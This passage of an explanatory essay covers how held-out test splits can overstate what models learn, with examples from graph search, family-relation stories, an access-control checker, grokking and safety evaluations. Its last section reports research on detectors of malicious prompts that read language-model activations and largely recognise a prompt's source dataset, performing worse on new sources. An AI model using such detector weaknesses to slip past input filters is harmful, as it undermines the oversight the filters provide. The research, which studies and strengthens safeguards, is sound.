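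It is less clear why the map forms. On tiny graphs, a lookup table of edges could fit the training data after two training steps, while the map took about 100. The table isn't much larger than the map either, because a path-star graph has only one edge for each node outside the centre. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute a similar map in a simpler model to the mathematics of its training, but leave the question open for transformers.

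Removing the centre would leave 10,000 separate chains, so a model can choose the first step correctly just by learning which nodes belong to the same chain. It can then follow memorized edges for the rest of the path. Perfect accuracy on held-out paths is therefore good evidence that the model can find paths in this graph, but no evidence that it searches or could find a path in another graph.

The star shape probably also explains why this test went so much better than the two-hop questions about isolated facts. In the two-hop questions, each entity had 20 facts, so up to 400 entities were two steps away. Only the relations in the question determined the right one, so knowing which entities were close together wasn't enough to answer it.

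### Splitting a tree at the leaf or at the first branch

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested stored graphs that require a decision at almost every step. In a tree-star graph, many branches leave the centre, and every node after that has two children until the leaves. The researchers split the paths in two ways:

- **At the leaf:** some leaves are for training and others for testing, so a test path can share all but its last node with a training path.
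- **At the first branch:** all the leaves on some branches are for training, and all the leaves on the other branches are for testing. A test path then shares only the centre with any training path.

In both cases, training includes every edge of the graph. The table shows how many held-out paths the transformer got completely right.

| Branches at the centre | Nodes per path | Split at the leaf | Split at the first branch |
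|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 96% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 88% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The leaf split is easier because nearly every test leaf shares a branch with a training leaf. In the graphs with four-node paths, each branch has four leaves. If 75 percent of leaves were in the training set, as in the star experiment, at least one of the other three leaves on a test leaf's branch would be in training 98 percent of the time. A model could copy that leaf's path and change only the end.

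In a path-star graph the two splits are the same, because each branch has only one leaf, so the perfect score on the star should be compared with the last column. Most scores in that column are far lower, though still far above chance, which is below 0.01 percent. They don't fall steadily with the size of the graph or the length of the path, so predicting the score for another tree from these five would be risky. When the model had to write the path from the leaf back to the centre, it scored perfectly under both splits, because every node has only one edge leading inwards.

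A report that a model "generalizes to unseen paths" in a tree could therefore mean an accuracy of 88 percent or 4 percent on the same graph. Such a report should state how much of a test path can occur in a training path.

### The same star in the prompt

Path-star graphs come from earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, who put a new graph in every prompt, with random node names and the edges in random order. Models trained in the usual way, to predict each next node, do no better than chance on new graphs. With 20 paths, for example, they choose the right one about 5 percent of the time.

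The failure comes from a shortcut during training. When the model predicts the third node of a path, its input already includes the correct second node, and only one listed edge leads onwards from there. The model can get every node after the first step right by copying the end of an edge, so these predictions don't help it learn how to choose the first step. At test time, it picks a path at random and follows it without error, even if the path leads to the wrong leaf.

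Per-node accuracy would hide this problem. On a five-node path including the centre, a model that always knows the centre and can copy edges gets the last three nodes right during training, because the input contains the correct earlier nodes. Scoring the first step separately, or requiring the model to generate the whole path on its own and match it exactly, shows that it has not learned to find the goal.

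### When random graphs are too easy

Even when every question has a new graph, a model may not need to search it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* describes a task with 24 one-way edges placed at random among 24 nodes. The model has to say whether a path leads from one given node to another. Connected pairs are one to four edges apart, and unconnected pairs are random. A transformer exceeded 80 percent test accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, which the paper attributes to shortcuts such as using a node's degree (the number of edges attached to it).

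Suppose a model uses such a shortcut and answers "connected" whenever at least one edge leaves the start and at least one enters the goal. It gets every connected pair right. A given node has no outgoing edges with probability (23/24)²⁴, or about 0.36, and no incoming edges with the same probability. The start or the goal is therefore cut off in about 1 − 0.64² = 59 percent of random pairs. If half the questions have connected pairs, this shortcut scores at least 80 percent without following any path.

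The paper removes this shortcut with a cycle task. Half of the graphs are a single ring of 2n nodes, and the other half are two separate rings of n nodes each. The model has to say whether two nodes are connected. In the single ring, these nodes are always on opposite sides, n steps apart. Every node has the same number of edges in both kinds of graph, so the model can't use node degree to tell them apart. Any n − 1 edges also look the same in both, so the model has to combine at least n edges to do better than chance.

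This task was much harder for transformers. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. A graph with n = 7 has only 14 nodes, fewer than in the random task. The models were trained on graphs of the same size as those they were tested on, so a move to larger graphs can't explain the difficulty. A high score on random graphs is therefore weak evidence of search unless the researcher has calculated what a degree rule would score.

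### Training that requires deep search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) controlled how far ahead a model had to look. Their model gets a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal. The lookahead is roughly the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong path from the start, whichever is shorter. If the only wrong path ends after one step, the model can rule it out without finding the goal, so the lookahead is 1 even if the goal is far away.

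Random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer, so a model that looks two steps ahead and otherwise guesses would do well on them. The researchers also built a balanced distribution, in which every lookahead up to a chosen limit is equally common and simple heuristics don't help. They trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each distribution, with at most 41 nodes per graph, and tested them on graphs that were not in the training data.

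The model trained on random graphs did badly on questions with larger lookaheads, including values such as 5 that were rare but present in its training data. The model trained on the balanced distribution was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. Both models had the same architectural limits and were tested on the same held-out graphs, so the first model's failure is explained by training data that seldom required search, and doesn't show that such a transformer can't search.

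A third model was trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. It could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones. The maximum graph size was the same as before, and a model trained on lookaheads of up to 20 could handle these larger lookaheads, so neither input size nor architecture can explain the limit.

Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on star-shaped graphs given in the prompt. It did reasonably well on balanced graphs, although Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had failed on stars. One likely reason is that the number and length of the paths varied, so the model could learn from short, easy paths first. The stars in the earlier work all had paths of the same length.

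### How the model searches

To find out what the trained models were doing, the researchers changed individual attention weights, which control how much information one position takes from another, and checked which changes affected the answer. They then traced the important connections back to particular nodes in the input. They applied this method to 2,000 held-out questions and found the same algorithm in almost all of them, but not in an untrained model.

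They call it path merging. The model keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and extends all of these sets at the same time. In the chain A → B → C → D → E, it can work like this:

1. The first layer records each edge, so A's set includes B, B's includes C, and so on.
2. In the second layer, A takes over B's set and can now reach C. Meanwhile, C takes over D's set and can reach E.
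3. In the third layer, A takes over C's set and can reach E.

The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, from one step to two, four, eight and so on. At this rate, six layers would cover 32 steps, far more than the 14 that the third model reached. But the model didn't always merge the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that this wasn't necessary, because the model had more layers than the lookaheads in its training data required.

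The third model is a useful example because it passed every test within its training range, its internal workings matched a real search algorithm, and it still failed at a lookahead of 15. Finding the right kind of algorithm inside a model doesn't remove the need to test how far that algorithm reaches. (The method also can't exclude the possibility that the model uses other heuristics alongside path merging on some questions.)

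As the maximum number of nodes grew, models with eight layers and a fixed width became very unlikely to learn even their training distribution. Larger models did not learn reliably from fewer examples. In these cases a held-out test reveals little about generalization, because the model hasn't mastered the training task. The models were tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the effect of training data than about the limits of large language models.

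### One training shape, many test graphs

Depth-first search needs less lookahead, because it explores one branch at a time and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model can write each move as a step in its answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves bounds on the layer size a transformer needs to search this way, where size is the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision. For a dense graph with N nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N². With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough, however long the search takes.

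In their two-layer design, the first layer puts both ends of each edge in one position, and the second has two competing heads. One head gives a high score to every node directly reachable from the current one, but cancels the score for any the search has already visited. The other gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbor if there is one, and otherwise goes back.

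More layers allow the model to look ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for k ≥ 3, a transformer with k layers can check whether a move leads to the goal within

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. This gives 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 17 for seven. Each additional layer doubles the reach of a stored set, much as in path merging. The formula describes what one particular design can do and is not an upper limit, since Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model handled a lookahead of 20 on a simpler task.

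They also prove that training can find the two-layer solution, using an unusually strict split. All the training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends. The node names are rearranged in every possible way, so the model cannot rely on particular names. It has to learn to enter each dead end, come back and try the next. By the theorem, the probability of a wrong move then approaches zero on every graph with the same number of nodes.

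In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model, with enough training, chose a correct move at all 64,325 points tested in searches of 300 random graphs, including graphs with cycles. This is much stronger evidence that the model learned a search procedure than success on new graphs from the training source would be, because most of the graph shapes in the test never appeared in training.

However, the researchers built much of the procedure into the model. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, chose special starting values for the rest, and trained only the weights that determine where the two heads attend. The test also doesn't hold out node names or graph size. Each node has its own place in the vectors, so the model cannot represent a 17th node. The result shows that training on a single shape can be enough for the model to learn to choose between going forward and going back,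 but not that an ordinary transformer would learn the rest of the procedure from the same data.

### Family stories that change several things at once

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) uses short stories about invented families to test whether a model can follow a chain of relations in ordinary text. If a story says that Ruth is Dana's mother and Carl is Ruth's brother, the model has to work out that Carl is Dana's uncle. The family relations form a graph, which is given in the prompt, and the chain length k is the number of facts needed for the answer.

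People wrote 6,016 short passages expressing chains of one to three facts, and a program joined these passages to make longer stories. The benchmark can hold out three things:

- **Wording:** the test uses passages that never occur in training.
- **Combinations of rules:** training includes every rule for combining two relations, but not every longer combination of these rules.
- **Length:** the test needs longer chains than any in training.

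Sinha and colleagues keep all chains of two facts in the training set. Otherwise, the test could unfairly require a rule that a learner couldn't have learned from training.

They describe every story as having new, previously unseen entities, but only the families are new. The program draws names at random from a list of 300, so the same names recur in training and testing. In 10,000 stories with four characters each, a name would appear about 133 times on average. Choosing names at random stops the model from linking a name to a relation, as this test requires, but the test doesn't show whether the model could handle a name it had never seen.

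In the original experiments, models that read the stories, including BERT, generalized much worse than a graph neural network given the relations as a graph. Both had to combine the same relations, so the gap suggests that much of the text models' difficulty was in extracting them from the text. Human results also suggest this. Paid annotators with limited time got over 70 percent right on chains of up to three facts and 40 to 50 percent on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right.

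A low score on long CLUTRR stories can have several causes, because these stories combine new wording, more text and more reasoning steps. Testing new wording at familiar chain lengths, and longer chains with familiar wording, would help separate these causes. Adding irrelevant facts to short chains, which the benchmark also allows, would show how much of the remaining drop comes from having more text to read.

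## Testing when every input can be listed

Some systems accept so few different inputs that a researcher can test them all. Suppose a model decides who may use a company's files. Every request names one of six roles, one of four classes of data, one of eight actions (such as reading or deleting) and one of two times of day. That makes 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 384 possible requests. Under the intended rule, the action and the time don't matter. The model should allow a request if the role's clearance is at least as high as the level of the data:

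| Role | Clearance | Public (1) | Internal (2) | Confidential (3) | Secret (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 1 | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Contractor | 2 | allow | allow | deny | deny |
| Clerk | 2 | allow | allow | deny | deny |
| Analyst | 3 | allow | allow | allow | deny |
| Manager | 3 | allow | allow | allow | deny |
| Director | 4 | allow | allow | allow | allow |

### Two claims about the same model

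Running the model on all 384 of these requests shows whether it gives the right verdict on each one. The result holds whatever the model saw in training, so no held-out test is needed. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat such a run as a brute-force proof, which is long but gives the exact accuracy.

This works only if the model always gives the same verdict on the same request, but the output of many language models is partly random. A model that gets each request wrong once in 1,000 tries would still pass a single run of all 384 requests about 68 percent of the time. The tester therefore has to make the output repeatable or run each request many times.

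The claim that the model has learned the clearance rule is different, because a lookup table with 384 entries gives the same verdicts. If the model will only ever receive these requests, the difference may not matter. It does matter in cases like these:

- The company adds a seventh role. A model that applies the rule needs only the new role's clearance, while the table has no entry for it.
- The company raises contractors to clearance 3. A model that applies the rule to a stated clearance needs one changed number, while the table needs 16 new verdicts.
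- Employees start writing requests in their own words. With just five ways of phrasing each of the four parts, there are already 384 × 5⁴ = 240,000 possible texts, and real employees won't keep to five.

### Holding out requests, pairs or roles

To test whether the model learned the rule, the researcher has to keep some requests out of training. A random fifth is a poor choice because it almost never removes every request for a given pair of a role and a data class. Each of the 24 pairs occurs in 16 requests, and the probability that all 16 land in the test set is about 0.2¹⁶, or 7 in 10¹². A table with one verdict for each pair therefore passes the test, although it contains no clearances. Random splits of two-digit sums have a similar problem, since they almost never remove a digit transition from training.

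The random split is evidence against the 384-entry table, but weaker evidence than one might expect. The table has no entry for a held-out request, but if it returns "allow" by default, it will be right about 62.5 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, a score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Holding out all 16 requests for a pair exposes a model that has learned the 24-entry table, but the test is fair only when the training data determines the held-out answer. If only analysts' requests for internal data are held out, the training data shows that analysts may use confidential data, so they must also be allowed internal data. If only their requests for confidential data are held out, the training data shows just that they may use internal data and not secret data. Their clearance could then be 2 or 3, and no learner could tell which. When one pair is held out at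 a time, the test is fair for 14 of the 24 pairs.

A rival can still get some of the 14 pairs right by finding another role with the same verdicts on the other three data classes and copying its verdict on the held-out one. This works for eight pairs, because contractors have the same permissions as clerks, and analysts the same as managers. The other six pairs belong to the visitor and the director, whose permissions match no other role's. These six are the most informative pairs to hold out, so it makes sense to report them separately.

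Holding out a whole role removes 64 requests from training. This is fair only if each request states the role's clearance, since the model couldn't learn it any other way. But once the clearance is stated, a model could answer from a memorized table with one verdict for each combination of clearance and data level. When contractors are held out, the clerks' requests fill in every entry this table needs, because clerks have the same clearance. Holding out a single role leaves gaps in the table only if that role is the visitor or the director, whose clearances no other role shares.

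There are also only six roles to hold out, so the test has at most six independent folds (rounds of training and testing). The 64 requests in a fold don't count as 64 separate pieces of evidence, because they all depend on the same clearance. If a model handles all six held-out roles, and we treat them as a random sample of possible roles, we can be 95 percent confident only that it would handle more than about 61 percent of new ones. If it handled 59 invented roles without a failure, that lower bound would rise to 95 percent.

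### How many examples identify a rule

The version space is the set of rules that agree with all the examples seen so far. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that leaves only one rule in that set. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) apply both ideas to an editor for an AI assistant's memory, where a user decides how the assistant may reuse a remembered event, such as buying a desk for a temporary workspace.

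A rule for a one-off choice like this has two settings. The first is whether the assistant states the fact when asked. The second is where it uses the fact for recommendations, which can be in no task, only the original task, or any task. Tonni and Shahid compare the six resulting rules on 16 possible requests.

Before saving a rule, the user sees a preview with one request that the rule allows and one that it blocks. For example, the user may want the assistant to state the fact when asked and to use it only for the original task. This rule allows three of the requests and blocks 13, so there are 39 possible previews, none of which identifies the rule. In 36 of them, all six rules block the blocked request, so it doesn't eliminate any of them. Three well-chosen requests are enough to identify any of the six rules. Two are too few because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four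 rules.

In a small pilot, 20 people chose a rule and saw a preview with an uninformative blocked example. Ten then mispredicted or were unsure about at least one of two further uses. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that better previews would help.

The most efficient tests may also fail to settle what the user needs to know. For a stated preference, the editor has 12 possible rules. Tonni and Shahid found that two tests chosen to divide the remaining rules as evenly as possible left all three recommendation settings open. One request about a different task would have shown whether the assistant could reuse the memory there.

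In the access example, the number of tests depends on what we assume about the model:

| Assumption about the model | Possible rules | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| It compares a fixed clearance for each role with the data level | 4⁶ = 4,096 | 12 |
| Its verdict depends only on the role and the data class | 2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million | 24 |
| None | 2³⁸⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹¹⁵ | 384 |

Under the first assumption, two questions per role are enough. The tester asks about confidential data first, then about secret data if the model allowed the request and about internal data if it didn't. Someone who already knows the permissions can specify them uniquely with ten examples: the highest level allowed and the lowest level denied for each role, except the visitor and the director, who need one example each. It is unfair to hold out any of these ten pairs, because each provides information that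 no other pair does.

Tonni and Shahid can rely on short tests because the editor's software always follows one of the listed rules. A neural network is not guaranteed to do so. It might follow the clearance rule except when a director asks to delete secret files at night. The 12 tests would almost certainly miss this exception, but running all 384 requests would find it. For a claim about behaviour, it is therefore safer to run the whole list than to assume that the model follows a simple rule.

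### When the answer to one question gives away another

Even a short list can contain effectively the same question twice, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small language models on the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The software measures every model on all 81, but for tests of rule learning it trains on a random 57 and holds out the other 24.

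As with Shintani's two-digit sums, the pairs are ordered, so 5 + 3 can be in the training set while 3 + 5 is in the test set. When a held-out addition has two different digits, the probability that its reverse is in the training set is 57/80, or 71 percent. On average, about 15 of the 24 held-out additions have their reverse in the training set, so a lookup table that ignores order would score about 63 percent on ordinary sums.

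The leak also affects one of the toolkit's controls. In one test, the model learns to add 18 to every sum, so 3 + 5 gives 26. In the control, each addition gets its own random offset between 1 and 18. The manual uses the control's score to measure what chance and memory can achieve without a rule. But the control draws separate offsets for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so reversed additions give almost no help to a table that ignores order. Such a table would get about 15 of 24 right under the rule and about one of 24 under the control. The toolkit's significance test would then give a p-value of about 0.00001, which would look like strong evidence for a learned rule.

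Holding out both orders together would prevent this. The toolkit also has a conditional rule for which copying the answer from the reversed addition is always wrong. The model has to add 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition is the best-studied task of this kind. It works like addition on a clock. With 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs, so a researcher can easily check them all. Researchers still train on only some of the pairs to see how the network handles the rest.

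In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late generalization now known by that name. They used tables for 97 numbers and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out the structure from the table alone. When they trained a network on half of the table for modular division, it fitted the training set in under 1,000 steps but took almost a million to reach similar accuracy on the other half.

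On some tables, the networks never generalized within the allowed training time. For x³ + xy² + y, they only memorized their examples, even when training included 95 percent of the table. A network that memorizes that much gets at least 95 percent of all possible inputs right without having found any pattern, so the researcher has to report accuracy on the held-out part separately.

Even perfect accuracy on the full table doesn't always identify the operation. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, apart from the names of the symbols. A network given only arbitrary symbols can't distinguish the two.

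In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the input pairs for addition modulo 113 and tested it on all the others. The model fitted the training set quickly but took about 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on the rest.

Reversed pairs can't explain this result, because when 30 percent of pairs are used for training, only about 30 percent of held-out pairs have their reverse in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) counted 798 to 827 such pairs among 2,494 held out from a 61-by-61 table, with 33 percent in training. Even when the reverse is in the training set, a network may not use it. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that under standard training, networks did not reliably give the same answer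 to a + b and b + a until they grokked.

Removing reversed pairs also shrinks the dataset. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), keeping only one order of each pair in a table of 53 numbers limited test accuracy to 85 percent. Increasing the table to 75 numbers restored the original number of examples and raised accuracy substantially, though not to 100 percent. Much of the drop therefore came from having less data.

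### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds numbers by combining rotations:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does this for several frequencies.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with standard identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
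3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours, because with k = 1 an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

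The researchers found these waves in the network's weights and activations, then tested whether its performance depended on them. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing nearly everything else slightly improved it. The researchers also concluded that this mechanism forms gradually, well before test accuracy rises, and that accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

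### A lookup table that passes an internal test

One common internal test keeps only the waves that depend on a + b and measures the network's accuracy with them alone. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi show in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) that keeping all such waves is equivalent to averaging the network's output over all pairs with the same sum. For example, the filtered output for 100 + 20 is the average over 113 pairs, including 99 + 21 and 98 + 22.

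To see what this test can establish, they applied it to a lookup table. For each of 3,830 training pairs, the table gave a score of 1 to the right answer and 0 to all others. For the 8,939 held-out pairs, it gave every answer 0, and the researchers broke the tie by choosing the lowest number. They repeated this on five random splits:

| Output of the lookup table | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
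| Unchanged | 0.76–0.91% (typically 0.88%, about chance) |
| Averaged over pairs with the same sum | 100% on all five splits |

About 34 of the 113 pairs with any given sum are in the training set, so the average gives the correct answer a score of about 0.3 and every other answer zero. The information about which pairs belong together comes from the averaging, not the table, and grouping pairs by their sum is most of the task.

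Without this control, a result from early in training would be easy to misread. One of Janati and colleagues' transformers got 0.30 percent of held-out pairs right, but 95.14 percent of all pairs after filtering. A table with no algorithm does even better, so the filtered score doesn't show that the network has a hidden algorithm it isn't using yet.

Needing only a few frequencies isn't decisive evidence either. When the researchers scaled the table's scores to correct for how often each answer occurred in training, any one of the 56 frequencies was enough for 100 percent accuracy after filtering.

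The opposite test, removing all the waves that depend on a + b, is more informative. The lookup table kept all its training answers, so it still got 30 percent of the full list right. Transformers that had solved the task fell to between 1 and 2 percent. Unlike the table, the transformers evidently relied on these waves even for pairs they had seen in training.

Nanda and colleagues' finished network got nearly all held-out pairs right without any filtering, so the control doesn't overturn their account of it. The control does weaken claims about algorithms in networks that still fail. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted wave patterns from networks that scored 0.40 percent and used those patterns to build idealized models that scored 95.8 percent. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. Its method differs from the averaging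 test, but here too the researchers supplied part of the structure when they built the idealized models. Applying the same extraction to networks that had only memorized random answers would show how much of the 95.8 percent came from the structure the researchers supplied.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

Networks can also solve the whole table in more than one way. Researchers call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, and an alternative the pizza. For a frequency w, the pizza algorithm's score for answer c is

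|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor makes the network less confident for some differences between a and b, but a network that uses several frequencies can still get every pair right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings led networks to learn different circuits, including these two. When both circuits get every pair right, it's impossible to tell which one a network learned by checking its answers.

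Running every input through one part of a network has the same limitation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied pizza networks for addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had run all the pairs and found that the middle layer doubles the frequency of the waves, but this didn't explain how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so together the neurons approximate an integral equal to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). This explanation let them bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs.

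### Proofs shorter than the full list

Gross and colleagues use proofs like this to measure how well researchers understand a network. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. With more than four numbers, they could not feasibly have run every input.

The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof based on this explanation can check groups of inputs together, but it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. More use of the explanation makes the proof shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy falls:

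| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

A proof about a table of unrelated answers can't be shortened this way, because knowing one entry doesn't help in checking the next. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy is therefore evidence that the network handles many inputs by the same mechanism. However, the worst-case assumptions add up from one part of a network to the next, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle to producing short proofs.

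Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which give 14,400 pairs. When run on every pair, the networks had an average accuracy of 100 percent. A proof based on the researchers' explanation of how the networks work took about a third of the time and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100. Many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit the explanation, though they were just as accurate.

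A failed proof doesn't show that a network uses a table, because the proof's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But a successful proof supports an explanation more strongly than some other internal tests do. Wu and colleagues repeated a set of interventions that an earlier team had used to check a different explanation, but on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results still appeared to support it.

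Even a short proof about the access checker could lead to the wrong conclusion. If a researcher proves that the action and the time never affect the verdict, only 24 cases remain to be checked instead of 384. But the same proof would work if the model used the 24-entry table. To support the clearance rule, the researcher would have to show that the model assigns one number to each role and one to each data class, and then compares them. That leaves ten numbers to check. The proof would still cover only the six existing roles, so the researcher would need to test new roles to find out whether the model can assign the right number to a seventh.

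## Choosing splits for safety evaluations

The access checker could receive only 384 different requests, so a tester could run them all. An assistant that answers customers can receive any text, so a safety test can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. These samples often cover less than their size suggests, because the designers write a few scenarios and then vary the names and wording to produce thousands of prompts about the same few situations.

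### A thousand prompts from ten scenarios

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant will refuse to give a customer's address to other people. The testers write ten scenarios, such as a request from a relative or a delivery firm, and paraphrase each one 100 times. The assistant refuses all 1,000 times. If these were 1,000 independent results, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent.

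A model's results on paraphrases of the same scenario tend to agree. If they always do, a test built from ten scenarios has only ten independent results, however many paraphrases it includes. Even with a perfect score, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate in new scenarios is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent.

Most real tests fall between these extremes. If n is the number of prompts, m the number of paraphrases per scenario and ρ the correlation between the results for two paraphrases of the same scenario, the effective number of independent results is

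n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 1,000 and m = 100, this gives 92 for ρ = 0.1 and 20 for ρ = 0.5. More paraphrases would hardly help, because at ρ = 0.5 the effective number can never exceed 10/0.5 = 20. More scenarios help a great deal. The table assumes that paraphrases always succeed or fail together and that the assistant never fails:

| Scenarios | Paraphrases of each | Prompts | Upper bound on failures in new scenarios |
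|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Counting prompts also makes a failure rate look too precise. If the assistant gives away the address in every paraphrase of two scenarios, its failure rate is 20 percent. The 95 percent interval is 17.5 to 22.5 percent if we count prompts, but 2.5 to 56 percent if we count scenarios. (Even the wider interval assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those the assistant will meet, which scenarios written by hand rarely are.)

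### Four steps

1. List the factors that generate the items. Here they are the scenario, the wording and the customer's name. Other tests also vary the language, the system prompt or the random seed.

2. Name the factor that will differ in deployment. If the assistant will meet the same ten situations in new words, that factor is the wording, and 100 paraphrases of each situation are a good test. If customers will bring new situations, it is the scenario.

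3. Hold out at that level. All paraphrases of a scenario should be on the same side of the split. As with the access checker's pairs, a random split would almost never keep a whole scenario out of training, so a model that had memorized one response per scenario would pass. The same applies to anything else that developers tune on examples, such as a system prompt or a detection threshold.

4. Count independent units at that level when computing uncertainty. One method is to draw ten scenarios at random from the ten, allowing repeats, keep all their paraphrases and recompute the failure rate, several thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. This doesn't work for a perfect score, because every redrawn set is also perfect, so the tester should use the exact bound of 26 percent instead.

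### Malicious prompts from a new source

Many companies put a detector in front of a language model to flag inputs meant to make it misbehave. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained such detectors on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out.

The main measure was the AUC, the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

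Fomin compared two ways of splitting the data. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, which makes it an instance-level split. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole dataset held out |
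|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4 to 8.8 percent, a 22-fold increase.

Another likely explanation is that the detector recognizes which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the source is often enough to tell whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source. It was right 96.6 percent of the time using Llama's activations re-encoded into more interpretable features, and 89.1 percent using the raw activations that the main detector reads.

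Based on the dataset sizes, a detector that always recognized a prompt's source dataset and scored the prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts would label about 90 percent of prompts correctly under cross-validation. Its AUC would be about 0.97, higher than the real detector's 0.912 on new datasets. But it would have no basis for scoring prompts from a dataset it had never seen.

Recognizing the source can't be the whole explanation, though. In one dataset, about half the prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from it doesn't help the detector classify the prompt. The detector still correctly classified 94.5 percent of that dataset's test prompts after training on the dataset, but only 69.1 percent when Fomin held it out. Fomin also removed the activation directions that best identified the source, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points instead of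 rising. Something specific to each dataset helps the detector, but it is hard to separate from what makes a prompt malicious.

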